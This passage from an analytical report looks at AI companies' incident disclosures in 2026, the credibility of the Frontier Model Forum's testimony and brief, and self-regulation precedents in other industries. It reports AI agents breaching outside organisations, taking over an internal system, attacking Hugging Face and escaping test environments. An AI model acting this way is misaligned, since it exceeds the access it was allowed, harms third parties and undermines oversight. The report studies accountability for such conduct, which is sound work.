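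Disclosure may have been faster in the Hugging Face case because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and begun a forensic analysis, so OpenAI had to expect that someone would trace it. Nobody in Australia had announced anything. Two cases are too few to establish that companies disclose faster when others are about to find out, but their incentives give us reason to expect it.

Google confirmed in September, only after a press report, that Gemini had got into three companies in May. The public dates don't show when Google found out. If it found out in September, it detected the problem very late but admitted it promptly. If it knew in June, it kept quiet for about three months and spoke when it no longer had much choice. Google may also have told the three companies privately, in which case the people who most urgently needed to know would have been informed, and only the public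 would not.

### Disclosures that hurt the company

Some companies did volunteer bad news. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations, in incidents going back to April. Meta made its own disclosure on 5 August. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, so admitting to three breaches at once was damaging. These disclosures deserve more weight than the companies' reassurances because they went against the companies' own interests.

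Anthropic and Meta made their disclosures soon after OpenAI's admission of 21 July, Anthropic nine days later and Meta fifteen. OpenAI's trouble may have prompted them to search their records for something similar, which would be a healthy response. It may also have made disclosure less damaging, since a company's breach attracts less attention when a rival has just had a bigger one, or made silence riskier, since journalists were now asking every developer the same question. All three explanations could be true. By the time Anthropic disclosed its breaches, the earliest was more than three months old, and how much credit the company deserves depends on how much of that time it was unaware of the breach.

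OpenAI's Black Hat talk also counts in its favour. According to Willison, the company traced the trouble to a training run that began on 7 May and said its agents had first gained indirect access to the internet on 26 May, about seven weeks before anyone outside heard of the problem. Outsiders could hardly have worked this out from Hugging Face's records. By August, OpenAI was under heavy pressure from the press and politicians, so the disclosure wasn't wholly voluntary. But the company could have said much less, and the detail lets other developers check their own systems for the same weaknesses.

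### No visible role for the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has no documented role in any of these five cases. In the Hugging Face case, which has the fullest record, OpenAI dealt directly with Hugging Face, the software vendor and the authorities. The Forum's members may have warned each other through its confidential channel, but outsiders wouldn't know. The Forum doesn't handle mandatory incident reports, so its absence from the notifications isn't surprising.

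The Forum's absence from the weeks before is more interesting. What OpenAI saw on 4 July seems to count as a capability of concern under the Forum's sharing agreement. A warning that week would have come too late to prevent the incidents involving Anthropic's models in April or Gemini in May, but it might have led Anthropic and Google to look for them sooner. It probably wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, which isn't a member of the Forum.

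## Whether a stake in the rules discredits what an industry body says

The Frontier Model Forum may have played no part in the incidents of 2026, but it did advise governments that year on how companies should report such things. In May it published its brief on information sharing and incident reporting, and in June its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to Congress. A critic could dismiss all of this advice without reading it, by arguing as follows:

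1. The Forum's members gain from some rules and lose from others.
2. The Forum speaks for its members.
3. Rule-makers depend on the Forum for information.
4. The information will therefore be slanted, and rule-makers should discount it.

The first three claims are each partly true, but the conclusion goes too far. Readers can check much of what the Forum says, and where they can, it hardly matters who said it. The critic's case is stronger on evidence that only the companies have seen and on what the Forum leaves out.

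### Two opposite charges of capture

Regulatory capture is the bending of rules or regulators towards the interests of the regulated firms. Critics accuse AI companies of two opposite kinds.

Some critics say the companies want weak rules. The campaign group Tech Oversight claims in *$653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists* that Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft, all members of the Forum, are pushing for a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, says all the money is on the side of no regulation and no accountability, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

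Others say the companies want strict rules that only large firms can afford. An audit that costs a few million dollars could put a start-up out of business but would only be a nuisance to Google. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made this accusation in September 2026. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown in AI development and an antitrust exemption so that rivals could coordinate it. Ferguson said of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, "They're asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge." CNA's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he gave this as his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

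Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, called Amodei's plan the latest of several efforts by Silicon Valley incumbents to "shape the regulatory landscape surrounding AI", according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The newsletter AI Central makes a similar charge about the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House that month. It argues that the signatories already have the controls the accord describes, but that smaller developers would have to build them if the accord became law.

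These critics aren't neutral either. Cohere competes with the Forum's members, and Ferguson has long opposed early regulation of AI. He told lawmakers that his agency wouldn't regulate it until after problems occurred, according to The Record's *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur*. In the FTC's *Seoul International Competition Forum Remarks* (2025), he warned that a "knee-jerk regulatory response" would "further entrench Big Tech incumbents". Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he thought competition among model developers looked healthy. What he said a month later doesn't contradict that, but it was a prediction, because a barrier that companies are still asking for can't have reduced competition yet.

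It would be inconsistent to dismiss Ferguson's argument because of his known views while complaining that people dismiss the Forum because of its funding. Whether he is right depends on which developers a rule covers. If only developers of the most powerful models had to report incidents, the rule wouldn't affect a start-up building small models, but it would add to the costs of a newcomer trying to reach the frontier.

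Both charges can be true of the same company. It might want one federal law in place of many state laws, and that law might be a light burden for it but a heavy one for its smaller rivals. The members have a stake in the rules, but a reader can't tell from that alone which way their advice will lean.

Some members have also asked for binding rules. AI Central reports that the accord's signatories spent September 2026 demanding binding federal oversight, although its examples come only from Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, and OpenAI dropped its opposition to safety bills in California. At the end of the month both companies signed the accord, which is voluntary and weaker than what either had demanded.

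Supporting a binding rule normally counts as speaking against one's own interest, but a company gives up little if it already does what the rule requires, or if it expects a law anyway and wants to help write it. A company would be more convincing if it backed a rule that its own recent conduct would have broken, such as a short deadline for telling a government that an agent has been inside its systems. Letting in outside evaluators falls between these two, since they might find something embarrassing.

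### What the members spend on politics

Lobbying spending gives some idea of how much the rules matter to the Forum's members. The figures below cover federal lobbying from April to June 2026. They come from *OpenAI, Anthropic surge to record lobbying spending ahead of midterms* and Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*, which give different figures for Google and Microsoft.

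| Forum member | Federal lobbying, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Amazon | $4.36 million |
| Google (Alphabet) | $3.57 million or $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million or about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

That comes to between $20 million and $22 million in three months, about seven times the Forum's annual income. The larger companies have spent at this level for some time. Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft together spent about $67 million in 2025, according to figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026).

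Anthropic and OpenAI, the two specialist AI companies, are newer to lobbying, and their spending on it is growing fast. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). From July to September, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, which Infobae reports was a record for each. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same period, the most of any big technology firm.

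Much of this money has nothing to do with AI safety. Google and Microsoft, for example, lobbied on trade, China, taxes and export controls. But OpenAI's third-quarter filing lists AI safety oversight and antitrust protection for information sharing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

People connected with the members have also funded election campaigns, on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation. Arab 48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Intercept into two networks of political committees. OpenAI's president and some of its investors back Leading the Future, which favours light regulation. People linked to Anthropic back Public First, which wants stricter rules, and Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a non-profit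 tied to that network, on condition that the money didn't go to election campaigns.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries for the November 2026 midterm elections, and about $8.5 million more before the general election. In one New York district, total spending for and against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI bill, reached $21.3 million. Quartz (2026) reports at least $265 million for the whole industry, but that is money committed through political committees, and some of it may not have been spent.

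This spending shows that the Forum's members have a lot at stake, which makes undue influence more likely, but it doesn't show that anything the Forum says is false. It also shows that the members disagree, at least about how strictly governments should regulate AI.

The Forum will probably say little on questions where Anthropic and OpenAI disagree, because it would struggle to take a side. Where all six companies want the same thing, such as confidentiality, legal protection for what they share, or action against Chinese copying of their models, nobody on the board has a reason to object to a slanted statement.

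### What the Forum's policy against lobbying covers

The Frontier Model Forum states in *Our mission* that it provides public benefits and "does not engage in lobbying". US tax law lets a business league lobby, so this restriction is voluntary. How much it matters depends on what counts as lobbying.

The main US law on this is the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which the U.S. Senate's *Definitions* sets out. It defines a lobbying contact as a communication on behalf of a client to a member of Congress, their staff or a senior executive official about legislation, regulations, government policy or certain other matters. The act then makes a long list of exceptions, including:

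- testimony to a congressional committee;
- comments sent to an agency in response to a public notice that asks for them;
- written answers to an official's request for specific information;
- speeches, articles and other material available to the public.

The exception for testimony was still in the U.S. Code in June 2026, when Meserole testified. The Forum can therefore testify before Congress, answer public consultations and publish briefs that give policy advice without any of this counting as lobbying under the act.

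If Meserole met privately with a White House official and urged them to drop a planned reporting rule, that would be a lobbying contact, but it wouldn't be enough to make him a lobbyist under the act. He would have to make more than one such contact and spend at least 20% of his working time for the client on lobbying over a three-month period. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* explains that an organisation has to register and file reports if it employs lobbyists. The lack of a registration is therefore weak evidence that an organisation never presses officials in private.

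Tax law defines lobbying separately, and its definition is stricter about testimony but narrower in other ways. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *26 CFR § 1.162–29* (2004), a lobbying communication refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. The rule exempts statements the law compels, but testimony for or against a bill can count. Views on agency regulations don't count. In one of the rule's examples, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a company that testifies in favour of a proposed regulation isn't lobbying because it mentions no legislation.

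In everyday language, "lobbying" covers much more. Confino's *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* reports that Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, thinks any attempt by an organisation to influence policy can count. By his standard, the Forum lobbies whenever it tells policymakers what they should do.

The Forum's mission page doesn't define lobbying, and its policy may be stricter than the law. Even under the legal definition, the policy has some value, because others can challenge advice that the Forum gives in public. But the policy doesn't make that advice neutral, and members can still send their own lobbyists to press for the same things in private.

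### How much rule-makers depend on the Forum

Fagan argues that regulators have to rely on the companies, because outsiders don't know how a company built its model or what it trained the model on. "Regulators will always be behind," he told Fortune when the Forum launched in 2023. But regulators have the power to make the rules, so he concludes that policymakers, not the companies or their non-profits, are responsible for guarding against undue influence.

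That is sensible advice for a policymaker who knows what question to ask. It doesn't help much with a danger that nobody outside the companies has heard of, so some of the responsibility has to stay with those who know about it.

Fagan's point is also about the companies. Governments can often get what they need without the Forum. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute test models themselves when they have access, and academics run public benchmarks. The Forum is hardest to replace as a source of information that only its members have, such as how often they find the same jailbreak, but it has published almost none of that so far. The testimony and the brief contain mainly public evidence and general arguments, which others can assess.

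### The testimony of June 2026

Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a House subcommittee on cybersecurity that he would "refrain from advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures". He then made several claims that matter for policy.

Meserole's first claim was that the hacking abilities of the newest models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, followed a long-standing trend and were not a sudden jump. He relied mainly on the software engineering test SWE-bench Verified. In early 2025, a group of AI security researchers predicted that the best score on it would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, a little below the forecast. Mythos scored 93%, which Meserole called only slightly above it.

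Six points is a small gap, but there isn't much room left near the top of the scale. The forecast implied that the best model would fail 13% of the tasks, and Mythos failed 7%. Models from the start of the year failed about 20%, so the failure rate fell by almost two-thirds within months. The test also measures skill at software engineering, which isn't the same as breaking into someone else's system.

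For hacking itself, Meserole listed earlier discoveries of security holes. An AI agent found one in a widely used database in the summer of 2024. In 2025, researchers at Berkeley found 15 previously unknown holes using that spring's models, and Google's agent had found about 20 by August. The list ends eight months before Anthropic published its results for Mythos. Meserole gave no comparable count for the newest models, so readers can't tell from the list whether those models follow the trend.

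Mythos also completed every task in a common hacking benchmark, so that benchmark can't measure how far above the trend Mythos might be. Meserole said later in his testimony that many public tests of hacking ability were close to their ceiling and no longer gave useful signals.

The claim is plausible but unproven. The software forecast is decent independent support, since it didn't come from the Forum. But Meserole cited no outside expert who had checked whether hacking ability followed the trend.

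The claim doesn't clearly serve the members either. If nothing unexpected has happened, there is less reason for emergency measures against a particular model, and the blame for any surprise falls on people who weren't paying attention. But Meserole also said that the trend was set to continue, and a legislator could easily take that as a reason for stricter rules.

His advice about channels fits the members' interests much better. He said policymakers should strengthen existing ways of sharing information "rather than creating entirely new channels". His examples were companies' voluntary dealings with CAISI, the Forum's own agreement and the established information-sharing centres for other sectors. This is a policy recommendation, although he had said he was not advocating specific measures. He named no bill, however, and the law doesn't count the recommendation as lobbying.

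Meserole argued that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than starting again. He is probably right about speed, since the AI information-sharing centre that the White House wanted in 2025 still hadn't appeared by late 2026. But he offered no evidence that existing channels are more effective, and part of his testimony suggests otherwise. He said policymakers' awareness of where hacking abilities were heading had been "relatively low". That was despite the voluntary channels with government and the Forum's public updates, which were already in place.

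The companies can also leave the existing AI channels, and they run one of them, the Forum. That is a reason to want a better argument than Meserole's, which cited no independent expert on this point, but it doesn't mean he was wrong.

He also asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. The members want something like this, since OpenAI lobbied on antitrust protection for information sharing the next quarter. Outside opinion is easier to find on this request. Mondaq quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, also thought existing laws were enough. Even OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, reportedly thought the companies didn't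 need a waiver to talk about safety.

But Meserole asked for guidance, which is a smaller favour than an exemption because it only explains how the agencies read existing law. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, and the department is reportedly considering updated guidance. Private parties could still sue the companies, though courts may find such guidance persuasive, according to Mondaq. This request serves the Forum's members, but it is also reasonable.

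Meserole was least careful about the copying of American models by distillation. He said that any effort to secure essential US infrastructure "will be ineffective" without a parallel effort to stop such copying. But a water company that patches a hole in its software is safer from every attacker who would have used it, whatever model the attacker has. Copying may well make the threat worse, but Meserole claimed much more than that, and his overstatement supports a policy that would protect his members' revenue.

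Some of the testimony went against the members' interests. Meserole said that their models pose credible risks to water, energy and healthcare operators with weak defences, and that nobody has worked out how to make AI agents secure. He also suggested limiting what agents can do, which would make them somewhat less useful. These statements are easier to believe because companies that sell agents had little to gain from them.

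### The warnings in the May 2026 brief

In its brief, the Forum accepts that governments need incident reports for oversight and doesn't oppose making them mandatory. It warns about several ways a reporting law could be badly designed.

One warning is that broad definitions will bring in so many reports that the serious ones get lost. Whether this happens depends on how many people the authority has to read them and whether companies mark the urgent ones. The Frontier Model Forum says industries such as aviation and nuclear power have taught useful lessons about information flows, but it cites no case in which too many reports hid a serious danger, and no independent expert who expects this problem in AI reporting.

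The brief acknowledges at the start that a scheme can be too narrow for real oversight. But where it discusses how to define a reportable incident, it describes the harm from definitions that are too broad or too vague and does not mention ones that are too narrow. A narrow definition could exclude something like OpenAI's incident of 4 July, when its agents took over an internal system days before they attacked Hugging Face. The members would benefit from a narrow definition, and the brief does not help a legislator recognise one.

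The brief also calls for the companies that would have to report to help write the definitions. They know what their monitoring can detect, so a government should consult them, but not only them. It could publish their proposals so that others can look for gaps.

The brief also warns that if a deadline assumes a company has already found the root cause of an incident, the company will either file an unreliable report or face an unrealistic burden. That is true, but only of laws that require an explanation straight away. A law could require a short notice within a day or two and the full analysis weeks later. OpenAI wouldn't have needed a root-cause analysis to tell the Australian government sooner about the Medicare portal. A reader in a hurry might still conclude from the brief that short deadlines are a mistake in general.

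The brief's last warning is that a duty to report doesn't give anyone the ability to respond. That is hard to dispute, and it doesn't obviously benefit the members. If anything, it supports governments hiring more people who understand these models.

### Private evidence and omissions

Readers can assess most of these claims without knowing who pays Meserole's salary. The benchmark scores are public, anyone can see where the list of discoveries ends, and a law can separate a first notice from a full analysis regardless of what OpenAI wants. Knowing the Forum's interests helps readers decide what to check most closely, but the arguments would have the same faults if a university had published them.

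Claims based on private evidence are harder to check. Meserole said that hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced agents in their operations, and cited reports by Google and Anthropic. Those companies saw the activity on their own systems, and outsiders mostly can't repeat the observation, so readers have to decide how far to trust the companies. That decision depends partly on the companies' incentives, which are mixed because a company that reports attackers on its service may look vigilant but also easy to misuse. The claim is easier to accept where governments have found similar activity for themselves. The Forum's statement that its sharing has improved its members' security has no such support.

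Omissions are the hardest to deal with, because a reader who suspects exaggeration can discount a figure but can't adjust for a fact that never appears. Meserole's testimony discusses attackers who misuse models but not models that break out of their tests by themselves, although by 4 June Anthropic's models had begun breaching outside organisations and Google's Gemini had got into three companies. There is no public evidence that Meserole knew about these incidents, and the companies may not have noticed them yet. But even if every sentence in the testimony was accurate, members of the subcommittee had no way to tell whether it left out such incidents because nobody had detected any, the companies hadn't told the Forum, or the Forum had decided not to mention them.

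People can reasonably hope that an independent source would mention a serious problem it knew about. They have less reason to expect this from a body whose board consists of the companies that had the problem. A legislator can partly compensate by asking direct questions, such as whether any member's model got out of a test environment in the past year, or whether any member objected to a passage in the brief and what the earlier wording was. The Forum might answer that its sharing agreement keeps such things confidential, but the refusal would at least be on record. Its policy against lobbying would be a weaker excuse, because US law doesn't count a written answer to an official's specific question as lobbying.

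## How industry bodies in other fields have handled safety information

The Frontier Model Forum was founded in 2023, so it has a short record of handling unwelcome findings. Older industries have longer records, and the table compares five cases from the United States.

| Body | Who controls it | Who gets the information | What happens to those who keep quiet | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
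| Tobacco Industry Research Committee and its successor | Cigarette companies | The public, in the companies' version | Nothing for decades, then lawsuits | The companies hid research for about fifty years |
| Responsible Care (chemicals) | Chemical companies | At first, mainly the trade association | Gentle pressure, no expulsions | Members cut pollution no faster than others, but may have had fewer accidents |
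| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Heads of nuclear operators | Members, one insurer and, in confidence, the regulator | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, possible referral to the regulator | Probably safer plants, but little for the public |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA | The regulator, the industry and the public, without names | They lose the chance of immunity | Many reports, but no reliable accident rates |
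| Information sharing centres (cybersecurity) | Mostly the companies in each sector | Members, sometimes government | Usually nothing | Little public evidence of who contributes |

### Tobacco

In January 1954, after newspapers reported studies linking smoking to lung cancer, the main US cigarette makers announced a joint research committee. They promised to pay for research on smoking and health and to cooperate with public health authorities. The committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research, had a panel of outside scientists and funded genuine research. But for decades it also told the public that nobody had proved that cigarettes cause disease.

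The Justice Department sued the companies under racketeering law. In 2006, after a nine-month trial without a jury, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them. According to her *Final Opinion*, the companies had known many of the facts about smoking's dangers for at least fifty years and had denied them to the public and the government. The contents list in vLex's copy of the opinion places the committee and its successor under the "enterprise", the legal term for the organisation through which the companies carried out the scheme.

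*DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (Blackstone Today, 2009) quotes a finding that different tobacco companies at different times suppressed, concealed and ended research, and destroyed documents, including scientific reports. They did this to maintain their public positions, protect themselves in court and avoid regulation they thought would harm them. These motives are clear examples of secondary interests, and having outside scientists on an advisory panel didn't stop the companies from acting on them.

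Kessler imposed only minor sanctions on the companies for this and complained that an appeals court had limited what she could impose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. But she ordered them to continue for 15 years to publish internal documents from lawsuits over smoking and health, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2006). Such documents can show what a company knew and when.

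The comparison between tobacco and AI is unfair in one respect. Cigarettes harm people who use them as intended, so an honest report would have threatened the tobacco companies' whole business. An AI company can often admit that its model has a dangerous ability, add safeguards and keep selling it, so its interests should usually be closer to the regulator's.

### Chemicals

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in 1989, five years after a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish between companies. The industry's main trade association required its members to take part in the programme.

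*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a programme with over 100 management practices and no required results. For example, a company had to reduce its waste continually, but could do so by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less office paper. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which nobody outside the company had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so.

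King and Lenox could test the programme because US law requires chemical plants above a certain size to report their toxic emissions to the government, whether or not they belong to the programme. They used 3,606 plants' reports from 1987 to 1996. To allow for differences in toxicity, they divided the amount of each chemical by the size of the spill that triggers emergency action. That threshold can be one pound for a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic and is 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

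They then had to allow for size, since a big plant normally emits more than a small one. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated the emissions *E*\* to expect from a plant with *s* employees:

*E*\* = *α* + *β*₁*s* + *β*₂*s*²

A plant's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions, put on a standard scale. A positive score meant the plant was dirtier than similar plants.

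Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, and members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms or plants, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, but this stricter analysis relied only on companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care didn't speed up members' progress than that it slowed their progress down.

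The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over these years. After 1990 non-members made cuts faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. One possible reason is that membership was what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen" that made good and bad companies look alike, so campaigners may have put more pressure on companies outside the programme. Another is that members measured their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. Similarly, the AI company that looks hardest for problems may report the most incidents.

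The companies chose whether to join, which also makes the programme's effect hard to measure. If those that struggled to cut pollution joined to get help, the programme would look less effective than it was. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) dealt with this by looking at each company's other plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the programme then costs Dow less, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to end up in the programme, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Comparing plants whose owners had stronger or weaker outside reasons to join gives a fairer estimate, provided that what Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't also make the Louisiana plant cleaner.

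Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so this would cancel out about three and a half years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft of the paper, which covered fewer plants, found no average change in pollution per employee, and found a 7–9% increase in air pollution only in some versions of the analysis. Neither the paper nor the draft found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

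The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different method gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents. One explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own property, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. By the same reasoning, an AI company should need less encouragement to fix a flaw that lets thieves steal its model than one that lets its agents break into someone else's systems.

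The association changed the programme after the early criticism. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie, responding for the industry, said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. Independent auditors began certifying members' management systems in 2005, and every member had to complete an audit by the end of 2007.

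Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents. In a 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues explain that certification requires a company to have a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals but doesn't limit emissions, which is a likely reason for these results. The external auditors that AI companies have promised to hire under the White House accord could have the same weakness if they confirm that a company has a testing process without looking at the results.

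### Nuclear power

In 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that following the government's rules wasn't enough and that the industry should enforce higher standards of its own. US nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year.

INPO describes itself in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in 2026. All 22 organisations licensed to run or build commercial nuclear plants in the US are members. Its board is made up of its chief executive and the heads of member companies, so INPO depends on its members about as much as the Forum does. But those directors can order changes at their plants, which the policy staff on the Forum's board probably can't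 do at their companies. INPO also has an advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside the nuclear industry, much like the one the Forum's founders promised.

INPO relies mainly on inspections, in which teams that include staff from other operators judge a plant against standards stricter than the law. INPO keeps the resulting ratings confidential, but they affect what the operator pays for insurance. A poor rating also exposes an operator to pressure from the others, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, a book about how nuclear safety changed after Three Mile Island, takes its title from this shared risk and credits the industry's self-regulation with surprising success.

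The regulator also sees INPO's findings, under tight restrictions. According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), the regulator's inspectors at each plant had to read INPO's reports but couldn't take copies or base regulatory action on them. They also checked that the operator had separately told the regulator about any serious safety problem in the reports. An operator that hid such a problem from the regulator therefore risked being found out if INPO had reported it.

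Unlike FINRA, the government-supervised self-regulator for US brokers, INPO can't fine its members, but it can refer a case to the more powerful nuclear regulator. King and Lenox report that by 2000 INPO had twice given the regulator its assessment of a member, and that in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

The public got much less from this arrangement. In February 1990, the regulator's staff were drafting a public notice about a type of relief valve whose faulty settings could disable a safety system. INPO then sent the operators its own confidential warning, so the staff dropped the notice. GAO found about 12 such cases in two years, a small number compared with the roughly 90 notices the regulator issued each year. GAO recommended that the regulator publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out.

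Most of the underlying facts were public, because operators had to report certain events to the regulator, which published the reports. INPO's analysis and its judgement of each plant stayed secret. INPO argued that publishing them would make operators defensive and less candid, and that operators would aim to satisfy the rules instead of exceeding them. A federal court agreed in 1990 that the regulator would work less well if it couldn't keep its promise of confidentiality to INPO. The Forum makes a similar argument for secrecy, but in its case the public has no comparable set of reports on the underlying facts.

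By INPO's own figures, US plants perform very well, with radiation doses and industrial accidents near their lowest levels ever. INPO also admits that emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024. It is hard to establish how much of the long improvement is due to INPO, because every operator joined and there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note this problem for industries in which nearly all firms join at once. The case for INPO rests on close observation by people like Rees, and nobody has tested it the way economists tested Responsible Care.

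### Aviation

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces aviation rules, set up the system in 1975 and handed it to the space agency NASA the next year. NASA doesn't punish pilots or sell flights, so it has little to gain from suppressing a report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes NASA as a third party that receives the reports.

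Suppose a pilot accidentally descends below her assigned altitude and nobody gets hurt. The FAA could suspend her licence if it finds out, so she has a reason to say nothing. But if she sends NASA a report within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the penalty, even if it learns of the mistake some other way. It also promises not to use the report itself against her, according to slides by NASA (2021). The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

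NASA's analysts include experienced pilots who can recognise a hazard in an unclear account. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* puts their combined flying time at more than 175,000 hours. The analysts remove the names of people and companies before adding a report to a database that anyone can search. An outsider can therefore learn about a confusing runway sign but can't find out which airline makes the most mistakes.

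NASA has received well over a million reports since 1976, so the scheme clearly gets people to report safety problems. But the reports don't show how common each problem is, and the reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating them as a statistically valid dataset. More reports about a runway might mean that it has become more dangerous, or only that more pilots wanted immunity.

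Unlike the Forum, the scheme takes reports from individuals, who don't need their employer's permission. An engineer at OpenAI who was worried by what its agents did on 4 July 2026 could have used a similar scheme to warn other developers. Keeping the company anonymous would be harder than in aviation, though, because there are thousands of flights a day, while a description of a new model's unusual behaviour might fit only one company.

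### Cybersecurity

Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), the sector hubs that inspired the White House's plan for AI, are the closest match to the Forum's sharing agreement. A bank that detects an attack can send other banks the address of the attacker's server, and they can block it within minutes. But a bank that never contributes usually gets the same warnings, so each member is tempted to leave reporting to the others, especially if a report might reveal that its own defences failed.

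Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in 2015 to remove companies' legal reasons for withholding information about cyberattacks. Companies that follow the act's rules are protected from lawsuits and antitrust law when they share signs of an attack or ways to defend against one. What they give the government is also exempt from public records requests. The act easily covers a stolen password or an attacker's server address, but it probably doesn't cover an AI company's finding that its own model could help design a pathogen.

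The protections have also been unreliable. The act was due to expire after ten years, and Congress let it lapse at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November, at first for only a few months. A company's lawyers would reasonably hesitate to approve a long-term sharing programme that depends on these protections.

Little public evidence shows how much each ISAC member contributes, because the exchanges are private, but the government's own automated channel gives some indication. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that sharing through that channel had fallen sharply since 2020, even though the legal protections were still in force. Protection from lawsuits may make companies that want to share more comfortable doing so, but it doesn't give other companies a reason to start.

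### What the more candid bodies had in common

Five cases can't prove what makes companies candid, particularly since the better bodies had several useful features at once. The most informative comparison is between nuclear power and chemicals. Member companies ran the bodies in both industries, and both industries acted after a disaster had damaged every firm's reputation. A strong regulator backed INPO, the nuclear body, which sent inspectors from outside the plant. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, initially relied on companies to grade themselves, and the association did little about those that made slow progress.

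King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who have no stake in the result and know enough to judge it. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a later piece for the Tuck School of Business, King said that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. AI meets only some of these conditions. The US government can credibly threaten companies, as it showed when it forced two Anthropic models off the market, but CAISI, the office that knows most about testing models, depends on the companies' consent.

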